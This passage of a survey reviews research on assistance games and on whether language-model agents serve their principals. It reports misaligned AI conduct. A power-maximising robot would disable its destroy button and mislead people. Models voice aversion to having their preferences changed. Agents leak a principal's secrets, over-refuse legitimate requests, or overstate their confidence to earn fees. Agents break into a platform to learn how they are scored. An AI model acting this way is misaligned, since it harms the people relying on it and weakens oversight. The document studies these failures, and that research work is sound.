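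To explore an assistant action, the search draws a human action from the network's predictions and estimates the reward by averaging over the predicted goals. It repeats this until it reaches a situation it hasn't examined, which the network evaluates. After each batch of games, the network learns to suggest the actions the search preferred and to predict the true goals, which the training program knows. With one fixed model of the human, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house and reduced the human's building actions from 200 to 158, while the best PPO assistant built 7%. Switching off the search after training made no difference, so the network had learned to choose good actions without it.

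### A model of the human

An assistant trained in simulation needs a realistic simulated partner. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of human behaviour using 18 recorded building sessions from five people. Models that only maximised reward imitated people poorly. They finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, while people finished 25%. Models that copied recorded actions predicted people's next steps much better, but their small errors accumulated, and after 20 minutes they had finished at most 71% of a house, compared with 95% for people. The best compromise, piKL, searches for actions that earn high reward while staying close to the copied behaviour. One version finished 26% in three minutes and 91% in 20.

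Laidlaw and colleagues used this partner to compare AssistanceZero with two assistants modelled on current products. The first predicts what the human will do next and takes that action when it is confident, as code-completion tools do. The second starts from the first, then learns to imitate an expert human assistant.

| Assistant | House completed | Human building actions | Share built by assistant |
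|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the human | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates a human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real people also found AssistanceZero more helpful than the imitating assistant. Sixteen participants each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human, in varying orders. On a five-point scale, they rated the imitating assistant's helpfulness at 1.7, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human's at 4.0. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. If it built a wall too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

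This is good evidence that an assistance game doesn't have to be tiny to be useful, but weaker evidence that the approach beats current ways of training assistants. The imitating assistant learned from only nine sessions of expert help, and Laidlaw and colleagues didn't compare AssistanceZero with full reinforcement learning from human feedback, which doesn't fit easily into a game with a second player. The principal's utility was also unusually clear, because the blueprint was fixed, the human could see all of it, and the training program could score every block against it.

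For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues propose replacing the blueprints with a large collection of written tasks. One model would play a user with a task in mind, and another would judge whether the task was completed in the conversation. A coding assistant could instead be rewarded for passing tests that the simulated user can't see, which would give it a reason to look for bugs the user hasn't noticed.

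### Goals that emerge in conversation

Most people don't start a conversation with a complete plan. Someone planning a cake might first ask for "cake ingredients", then settle on a vanilla cake for 12, and mention only when asked that it mustn't contain dairy. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) adapts the assistance game to this case. It replaces the single fixed θ with a set of goals in ordinary language, which can grow, shrink and change during the conversation. The reward is the number of current goals that the agent satisfies.

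Exact inference is infeasible when a goal can be any sentence. The GOOD method instead uses a language model to propose possible sets of goals after each exchange, discard those that no longer fit, and rank the rest. In one version, the model compares the sets in pairs and judges which is more likely given the conversation. That set gets two winning points and the other gets two losing points. A set's score is the fraction of its points that are winning points, so a set with 6 winning and 2 losing points scores 6/8, or 0.75. The agent acts on sets with high enough scores and low enough uncertainty, and can ask the user about the others.

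In a small test on 30 multiple-choice questions, pairwise comparison found the right answer every time when it was among the candidates, while asking a model directly for the most likely answer worked about 60% of the time. When a model had to generate the candidates, every method scored between 27% and 37%. Better ranking can't recover a goal that isn't among the candidates, just as a robot can't learn preferences outside Θ.

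Ma and colleagues also tested GOOD on grocery shopping, household robotics and coding. In every domain, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat agents that used only the conversation or a summary of it, though GOOD used somewhat more computation. Language models played the users and did most of the scoring, but human raters gave similar rankings in a small comparison. GOOD's large lead in interpretability is less meaningful because the scoring penalised any system that didn't display its goals.

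GOOD is not claimed to find optimal policies. A reward that counts satisfied goals also doesn't penalise an agent for steering the user towards goals that are easy to satisfy.

### Keeping people's options open

Another approach is to help people without working out what they want, by giving them more options. Having more options usually helps someone achieve her goals, whatever they are. For example, a robot could put both coffee and tea within her reach instead of guessing that she wants coffee and bringing it to her. This is less useful than acting on a correct guess, but safer than acting on a wrong one.

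In an early version, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning Without External Rewards*, trained an agent to maximise the number of states another agent can reach within a few steps. In one of their grid worlds, the other agent can reach an apple only if the helper stands on a switch that opens a door. The helper doesn't need to know about the apple, because opening the door gives the other agent more places to go. In some tasks, helpers trained this way did as well as agents trained on the other agent's true reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues also found cases where maximising the other agent's choices led to poor behaviour.

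Counting the states a person can reach doesn't show whether she controls which one she reaches. *Empowerment* measures how much her actions determine what happens next. If she can choose freely among four rooms, she has 2 bits of empowerment, enough to pick one of four outcomes. If a machine carries her to a random room whatever she does, she can still end up in any of the four, but her empowerment is zero.

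*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers et al., 2025) applies the idea to code assistants. When a programmer types something predictable, her keystrokes have little influence on how the program turns out. An empowering assistant should therefore write the predictable parts and stop when she has a real decision to make. The method uses a language model to estimate how likely each continuation is in existing programs. The assistant then learns to produce the longest continuation whose probability is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.5. The first three together have a probability of 0.90, and the fourth lowers it to 0.45, so the assistant stops after three.

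In a study with 18 programmers, 78% preferred this assistant to an ordinary one whose suggestions had a length limit. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the ordinary assistant's, and later deleted less of the accepted text. But it made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person instead of 333, and its suggestions were about half as long. Each programmer therefore accepted an average of roughly 17 suggestions from it and 21 from the ordinary assistant. The programmers seem to have preferred it because it interrupted them less, even though it wrote less for them.

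These results are in tension with the Minecraft experiment, where an assistant that acted only when it could predict the human's actions saved her just 5 out of 245. Finishing a predictable line of code saves some typing, but it doesn't divide the work the way digging a foundation does while someone else starts on the walls. Ellis and colleagues also tested only short competition problems, and their method uses predictability as a rough proxy for empowerment instead of measuring it directly.

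### A robot that maximises human power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, design an objective for an agent that affects many people. Their robot forms no beliefs about anyone's actual goals. For each goal g that a person might have, it estimates V_g, the probability that she would achieve it if she tried, given her mistakes and what others are likely to do. Her power, in bits, is

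W = log₂ Σ V_g².

Squaring the probabilities favours reliable options. Someone who is certain to get whichever of two outcomes they choose has log₂ 2 = 1 bit, while someone who can aim for any of four but succeeds only half the time has log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits.

To combine people's power into one measure, the robot adds up 2^(−W) for everyone, where W is a person's power in bits, and tries to keep the total low. Taking away a person's last two-way choice reduces their power from 1 bit to 0, which raises their contribution from 0.5 to 1. No increase in the power of another person who already has 1 bit can fully make up for this, because that person contributes only 0.5 to begin with. The robot also chooses better actions more often instead of always choosing the best one, because the formula may leave out parts of power that matter.

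Heitzig and Potham work out how such a robot would behave in simple situations. It would limit the number of options it offers, since too many lead to mistakes. It would ask for confirmation before obeying, about twice in one example where people err 10% of the time. But it might also give people false beliefs about each other if accurate ones would make them less able to achieve their goals. If it had a pause button and a destroy button, it would usually disable the destroy button, and it might disable both if it considered itself very helpful. A robot in the off-switch game can learn from a button press that its plan was bad, but the press gives a robot that maximises power no evidence against its objective, because that objective doesn't depend on what people actually want.

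The experimental support so far comes from a small grid world with one robot and one human behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. Because there was only one human, the experiment didn't test how the objective divides power between people.

### What happens to bystanders

Giving one person more options can take options away from someone else. An assistant that keeps reserving meeting rooms for a manager, for example, makes it harder for everyone else to meet. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) measure this effect in 5 × 5 grid worlds with a user, a bystander and an assistant that serves only the user. They use the term *bystander disempowerment* when the bystander has less empowerment under the trained assistant than under one that acts at random.

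They trained assistants with two objectives, maximising the user's empowerment and helping with the user's inferred goal. They also varied the assistant's abilities, using 100 random layouts for each level.

| What the assistant can do | Layouts with disempowerment: maximising empowerment | Layouts with disempowerment: inferring the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
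| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The layouts were the same for both objectives, so the differences in each row come from the objective. Among the more capable assistants, inferring the goal was much worse for bystanders. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as interference and freezes her to remove it. The other assistant plans for a bystander who moves at random, so it has less reason to stop her. But that seems to be a lucky result of how it models her, since neither objective gives weight to her interests.

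Some bystanders lost control because the assistant did nothing. In one layout, the bystander starts trapped in a corner behind a box. The assistant can move the box, but the user never needs to reach that corner, so the assistant leaves the bystander there. In another layout, by contrast, the assistant pushes boxes towards the bystander's goal, can't pull them back, and then stands on the goal for the rest of the game. The percentages show how often bystanders lost some control, not how much they lost.

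An obvious remedy is to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on 106 layouts where the original empowerment objective had harmed the bystander. The new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned significantly less reward. Yang and colleagues weighted both people equally, and they point out that no ground truth determines who should have priority. The assistant would also have to know what every bystander can do, which is unrealistic when many people share a space.

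## Do trained language models pursue their principal's objective?

The training program for the Minecraft assistant has a blueprint of what the user wants. Developers of language models have no equivalent description of what their users want, and they don't write an objective into the finished model. They choose which behaviour to reward, and the model acts on whatever the training has produced.

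### Many objectives fit the same training

Suppose a developer trains a booking assistant on 10,000 conversations with travellers and rewards it when a scoring program gives the conversation a high mark. The assistant might learn to find travellers good flights, to please whoever is typing, or to get high marks from the program. In all 10,000 conversations the person typing is the traveller, and the mark is high when she gets a good flight, so the three objectives lead to the same bookings and earn the same reward. They lead to different behaviour when the assistant has to negotiate with an airline's agent, or when it finds a way to raise its mark without booking anything.

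More conversations of the same kind wouldn't reveal which objective the model pursues, just as another year of watching someone drink coffee doesn't reveal whether she likes it. The theory of assistance games implies that the first objective is the right one, but it doesn't give developers a way to make training produce it. The difference can matter in practice. When the evaluation group METR investigated the agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, it concluded that their main motive seemed to be learning how their evaluation was scored.

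### Can training be an assistance game?

Filan (2021) interviewed Hadfield-Menell, who presented assistance games as a tool for analyzing how people convey their goals to machines. Hadfield-Menell pointed out that a language model has trillions of parameters but that people make only hundreds of decisions about its training data, and he asked whether that is enough. Shah responded that assistance games describe deployment better than training, because a deployed system can learn from a person who is present, while during most of training there is nobody to learn from.

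Shah later put the objection more strongly. Deep learning searches through an enormous number of possible programs for one that scores well, and the program it finds is the intelligent part. To be safe in the way that assistance games are meant to be, that program would have to keep track of what people might want and narrow it down by watching them. But developers control only what the program does on the training inputs. Only some of the programs that do well on those inputs reason like an assistance-game robot, and nobody knows how to choose those over the others. In Shah's view, the theory answers the question of what an AI system should do, but the question of how to make a system do it is more pressing.

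Supporters of the framework can reply that developers could include a simulated user and a judge in training, as *AssistanceZero* proposes. An assistant trained this way has a reason to ask questions, because it earns its reward over the whole conversation. It also gains less from deception. Suppose the user wants a calendar program that handles leap years, and the assistant delivers one that doesn't but assures her that it does. She might be satisfied and rate it highly, but a judge given the task's requirements would mark it as a failure if it were good enough to detect the fault.

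Researchers have since begun training assistants on simulated users, though not quite in this form. According to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), the simulated user is usually an ordinary language model told to play the part, and such models are more predictable, cooperative and orderly than people. An assistant trained with them may rarely meet a user who forgets to mention an essential detail. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) tests simulators that privately assess each reply before answering it. After training, a small assistant with 1.5 billion parameters met more of the requirements on a checklist test, whichever simulator it had trained with. Its reward came either from a judge reading the conversation so far or from the simulator's own assessment, so a convincing false claim could still earn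 a reward. This method is closer to training on human feedback than to an assistance game.

The reply also leaves half of Shah's objection unanswered. Even a perfect training game would reward behaviour only in the conversations it sampled, so developers would need another way to find out which objective the model had learned.

### Asking a model what it prefers

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure the preferences that training produces. They wrote 500 short descriptions of events, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed pairs of these events to 23 language models and asked each model which it preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated the questions with the options in both orders and counted how often a model chose each event.

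Next they fitted a utility function to the counts. Each event x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model chooses x over y is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y))/√(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the better event 84% of the time. A function that also predicts answers left out of the fitting is evidence that a consistent ranking lies behind them.

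Larger models had more consistent rankings. Mazeika and colleagues checked for cycles, such as preferring a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot and a parrot to a kayak. Random answers would produce cycles in a quarter of all sets of three options, but the largest models produced them in fewer than 1%. Larger models also valued gambles at close to the average value of their possible outcomes, as expected-utility theory requires. Simple statistical tools could predict a model's utilities from its internal activity, and the predictions were more accurate for larger models. The researchers conclude that language models have value systems "in a meaningful sense".

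Mazeika and colleagues found some of the models' values disturbing. By their calculation, GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were also more averse to futures in which their strong preferences had reversed. One would expect this aversion in an agent with a fixed objective, although they note that it doesn't show models resisting changes.

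### Do the answers reveal an objective?

A model could rank events consistently without acting on the ranking. For example, it might have learned how a typical writer would rank them and use this knowledge only when asked. Mazeika and colleagues tested the link between ranking and behaviour with open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time. This is some evidence of a link, but the models were still answering questions about preferences, not doing a job for a principal whose interests conflicted with their rankings.

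The method can also hide instability. A model that always answers "A" chooses each event half the time when the order varies, so it counts as indifferent between them. Averaging over the two orders correctly removes a bias that has nothing to do with the events, but the resulting smooth utility function can summarise individual answers that depended on the layout of the question.

The exchange rates between lives are more fragile than the rankings. Mazeika and colleagues fitted curves of the form

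U(N) = a ln N + b

to the utility of N lives in each country. If two countries have the same a, and their values of b differ by g, the exchange rate between them is e^(g/a). With a = 0.5, a gap of 1.15 implies a rate of ten to one, and half that gap implies about three to one. Small differences in the answers therefore turn into large differences in the apparent value of a life. GPT-4o's ranking of countries may be real and still be a poor guide to what it would do if lives depended on it.

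Mazeika and colleagues also tried to rewrite a model's preferences to match those of a citizens' assembly. They simulated the assembly by having a language model answer as people whose profiles came from US census data. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to give each answer as often as the simulated citizens did. On test questions, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, and its political bias on a separate set of policies visibly shrank.

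This result shows that ordinary training can change a model's stated preferences and that the change carries over to new questions. It gives less evidence about behaviour. In open questions, the model named its own top-rated option 36.6% of the time before training and 30.0% afterwards, so its new preferences predicted its free choices rather poorly. The training target was also one language model's guess about what citizens would say, without the deliberation that makes real assemblies attractive. A principal using this method would need a better record of her own utility.

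### Working for one party while talking to another

A more direct test is to give an agent a principal and see whom it serves. In most chatbot conversations, the user is both the principal and the only other speaker, so a chatbot that helps the speaker also helps its principal. PrincipalBench, the test in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026), separates the two roles. An agent gets private instructions from its principal and then talks to somebody whose interests may conflict with the principal's.

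In one example, the principal is selling a used car for $15,000. She would accept $12,000 but wants the agent to keep this secret. When the buyer asks for the lowest price, a disloyal agent tells him. When he offers $11,500 and threatens to leave, the agent accepts and adds that the seller is "pretty motivated". An agent could avoid these failures by refusing every request, so the benchmark also includes harmless requests from the principal, such as summarising her notes.

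The benchmark has 75 such cases. Li and Shi compared 13 models on 36 of them, using three system prompts and repeating each test five times. Nine models failed in at most 19.5% of runs. GLM-4.6 failed in 46%, GPT-5-mini in 53.6%, GPT-5 in 71.1% and Qwen3.5-27B in 75.3%. The three worst models leaked private facts in only 3% of runs but refused legitimate requests in 67%. The nine best leaked private facts in 12% and refused legitimate requests in 14%.

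Li and Shi attribute leaks and concessions to a habit of deferring to the current speaker, which models learn from human feedback. That habit would be a mild form of an objective that competes with the principal's. The models that refuse most often clearly have a different problem, since they defer to almost no one. Li and Shi did not run a comparison on ordinary single-user tasks, so the frequent refusers may just be cautious everywhere.

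One follow-up suggests that agents sometimes refuse their principals because they confuse them with the other party. Li and Shi wrote a prompt with seven loyalty rules, which among other things told the agent to treat the other party as a stranger whose urgency is a negotiating tactic. The prompt cut Qwen3-32B's failure rate from 25% to 12%, but it made models that refused often perform worse. It also led agents to refuse their own principals, in 9 of 12 cases designed to reveal this. Labelling each message with its sender reduced this to 3. The label made the agent no more loyal and no better at bargaining, so most of those refusals must have come from mistaking the principal for the other party.

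Li and Shi also trained small models to imitate a larger one that had the loyalty prompt. Further rounds of training, more data and reinforcement learning all failed to get rid of leaks and over-refusals together, and they conclude that the trade-off is structural. That seems too strong, because an agent can answer its principal's questions and still keep her lowest price from the buyer. In their single-run figures for Llama-3.1-8B, a third round of training reduced both leaks, from 9 to 7, and over-refusals, from 20 to 15, out of 108. The trade-off may come from their training methods rather than from the task.

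### Training against an opponent

In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had more success by rewarding agents according to what an opponent could learn from them. Their LoyalAgent-Bench contains 10,298 cases in areas such as bargaining, complaints and financial advice. Some test whether an agent leaks information that the other side can exploit. Others test whether it changes its decision when manipulative material, such as a fake endorsement, is added to the evidence.

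For leaks, the opponent is a language model that sees only the conversation. It guesses the principal's private facts, and a judge scores how much it recovered. The agent's reward is

U − 0.5L,

where U is progress on the task and L is the share of private information recovered, weighted by how damaging each fact is. Suppose a tenant's agent must protect her budget, with weight 3, and her moving date, with weight 1. A reply that completes the task but reveals the budget has a leakage of 3/4 and scores 1 − 0.375 = 0.625. A reply that reveals nothing and makes two thirds of the progress scores 0.67. Refusing to talk makes no progress and scores 0.

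| Model | Leakage before | Leakage after | Correct decisions before | Correct decisions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% | 5.6% | 58.6% | 71.3% |
| Marin-8B | 56.6% | 13.0% | 51.6% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.7% | 19.0% | 53.7% | 65.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.3% | – | 84.1% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.3% | – | 87.9% | – |

Training reduced leakage by 31 and 44 percentage points in the two models with 8 billion parameters, and all three small models made more progress on their tasks. Most of the improvement remained when the agents faced an opponent they hadn't trained with. But these figures are for single replies, and a determined opponent in a long conversation gets many chances to cause a leak.

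The smallest trained model also did well on PrincipalBench, where it leaked in 10.2% of runs and over-refused in 11.1%. Li and Shi's best version of Qwen3-8B leaked in 12.0% and over-refused in 29.6%. The two started from different models, which may explain some of the difference, but the result is another reason to doubt that the trade-off is a fixed limit.

The remaining failures look more like carelessness than disloyalty. When trained agents leaked private information, they had typically steered the conversation away from the private subject, then revealed a private fact unprompted to support a legitimate request. When they decided wrongly, they had often ignored the fabricated claims but reasoned badly about the genuine evidence. An agent secretly working for the other side would have no reason to avoid the private subject or ignore the fabricated claims.

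General ability isn't enough to make a model loyal, however. Huang and colleagues trained the Qwen model on mathematics, and it got better at mathematics without becoming reliably more loyal. One version leaked a little less for the progress it made but became much easier to manipulate. A prompt telling the untrained model to reason about loyalty raised its share of correct decisions from 53.7% to 73.2%, more than the special training achieved. The model evidently had much of the necessary ability but didn't use it by default, probably because its earlier training had never given it a reason to distinguish its principal from the other people in a conversation. This pattern doesn't fit a rival objective or a simple lack of skill.

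### Whose interests do developers train models to serve?

Developers mostly train models to be helpful, harmless and honest. Huang and colleagues point out that these aims don't settle what an agent owes its principal when it deals with someone else. If a landlord asks a tenant's agent about the tenant's budget, an honest answer helps the landlord but costs the tenant money. Training for loyalty could also lead an agent to lie to protect its principal. Huang and colleagues put truthfulness and legal duties ahead of loyalty. In samples of 500 replies from each model, at most 3.1% contained false or misleading statements, and the rate was about the same before and after training.

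Anthropic seems to have met this problem in a commercial model. Li and Shi quote its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the document that accompanies the model's release. Anthropic had trained the previous version in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents, and found that this training had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". It dropped the training from the new version, which was more honest but also easier to scam and "less able to negotiate good deals". Li and Shi see this as their own trade-off at industrial scale. The comparison is loose, because lying is a different fault from refusing too much. But Anthropic did accept a model that bargains less well for its users in return for one that is more honest with everybody.

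### Deals that lose the principal money

In a negotiation over money, an observer can measure how well an agent serves its principal. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between language models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each one, a buyer who knew whether demand would be high or low bargained with a seller who didn't, and they had to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Both agents had instructions to reject any deal that would lose money.

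In the main experiment, the agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time. On average, each company's weakest model accepted loss-making deals in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle models and none for the strongest. Nearly all these deals came from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the only two models that don't reason at length before answering.

Buyers made more of these mistakes than sellers, probably because their calculation is harder. A seller only has to check that the payment covers the cost. Suppose a buyer orders 40 units to resell at $60 each, when demand averages 40 with a standard deviation of 10. It might expect revenue of $2,400 and agree to pay $2,300. But it sells fewer than 40 units when demand is low and can't sell more than 40 when demand is high, so it sells only about 36 on average. Those sales bring in about $2,160, and the buyer loses about $140. Liang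 and Xu caution that an agent may instead have worked out the loss and ignored its instructions. The principal loses the same amount either way, but the pattern fits poor arithmetic much better than a rival objective.

How the agents divided the profit varied by company, and poor arithmetic doesn't explain it. When models negotiated with copies of themselves, the buyer got 40% of the gains on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. The buyer's share was highest, at 91.4%, with Alibaba's strongest model, Qwen3-Max, which made no loss-making deals against itself and so could evidently calculate. It was also the weakest seller against the other companies' strongest models, keeping 27.3% of the gains. It may have learned to treat a buyer as a customer to please, which would be an objective that competes with its principal's, or it may just be bad at holding out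 for a price. Liang and Xu describe these differences without claiming to know their cause.

The patience specified in the prompt mattered more than the choice of model. Both agents knew how heavily each side discounted later agreements, and these discount rates accounted for 90% of the variation in the buyer's share that the design could explain. A principal can tell her agent to be more patient than she is. Like the owner who paid her manager a sales bonus, she may do better with an agent whose objective isn't exactly hers.

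### Overstating confidence to get the job

A principal also has to decide which tasks to hand over, often based on how likely the agent says it is to succeed. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies an agent that earns a fee for every task the user gives it, whether or not it succeeds. The agent knows its chance of success and reports it as high or low. The user then either pays the fee or does the task herself, which takes more effort but always works. She learns how good the agent is only from the tasks she hands over.

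In a two-round version of this game, honest reporting provably can't be an equilibrium when the reports affect what the agent earns. If the user believed that every agent was honest, she would attribute a failure after a confident report to bad luck. An agent with a poor chance of success could then claim a good one, collect the fee and keep its reputation. Some agents would do this, so the user's belief would be wrong.

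Arghal and colleagues then had a language model play the agent and told it the true chance of success on each task, so poor self-knowledge couldn't explain any misreporting. The model reported high confidence on 98.3% of the tasks it was likely to complete and on 56% of those it would probably fail. If the two kinds of task are equally common, a confident report from this model means a 64% chance that the task is one it is likely to complete, compared with 100% for an honest agent.

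The effect persisted when the model had to estimate its own chances of answering real mathematics questions correctly. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 9.6 percentage points outside the game, and the incentives doubled this gap. Its confidence also became less informative. When it reported at least 90% confidence, 86.8% of its answers were correct outside the game and 74.0% inside it.

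Arghal and colleagues estimate that in the two-round game, a user who took the model's reports at face value would lose 68% of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest agent. Even if she knew how the model misreports and responded perfectly, about 71% of that loss would remain, because the reports no longer contain the information she needs.

Lack of skill can't explain these false reports. When the model estimated that one report would earn it more than the other, it chose that report 95% of the time. It would have exaggerated even more if it hadn't underestimated how readily the user would trust it. But the experimenters supplied the rival objective, just as Malenfant's tests of moral hazard supplied the payoffs. The result shows that a model can serve whoever sets its incentives at the expense of the person relying on its reports, not that it pursues fees when nobody has mentioned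 them. A company that earns money from each task has a reason to set the incentives this way.
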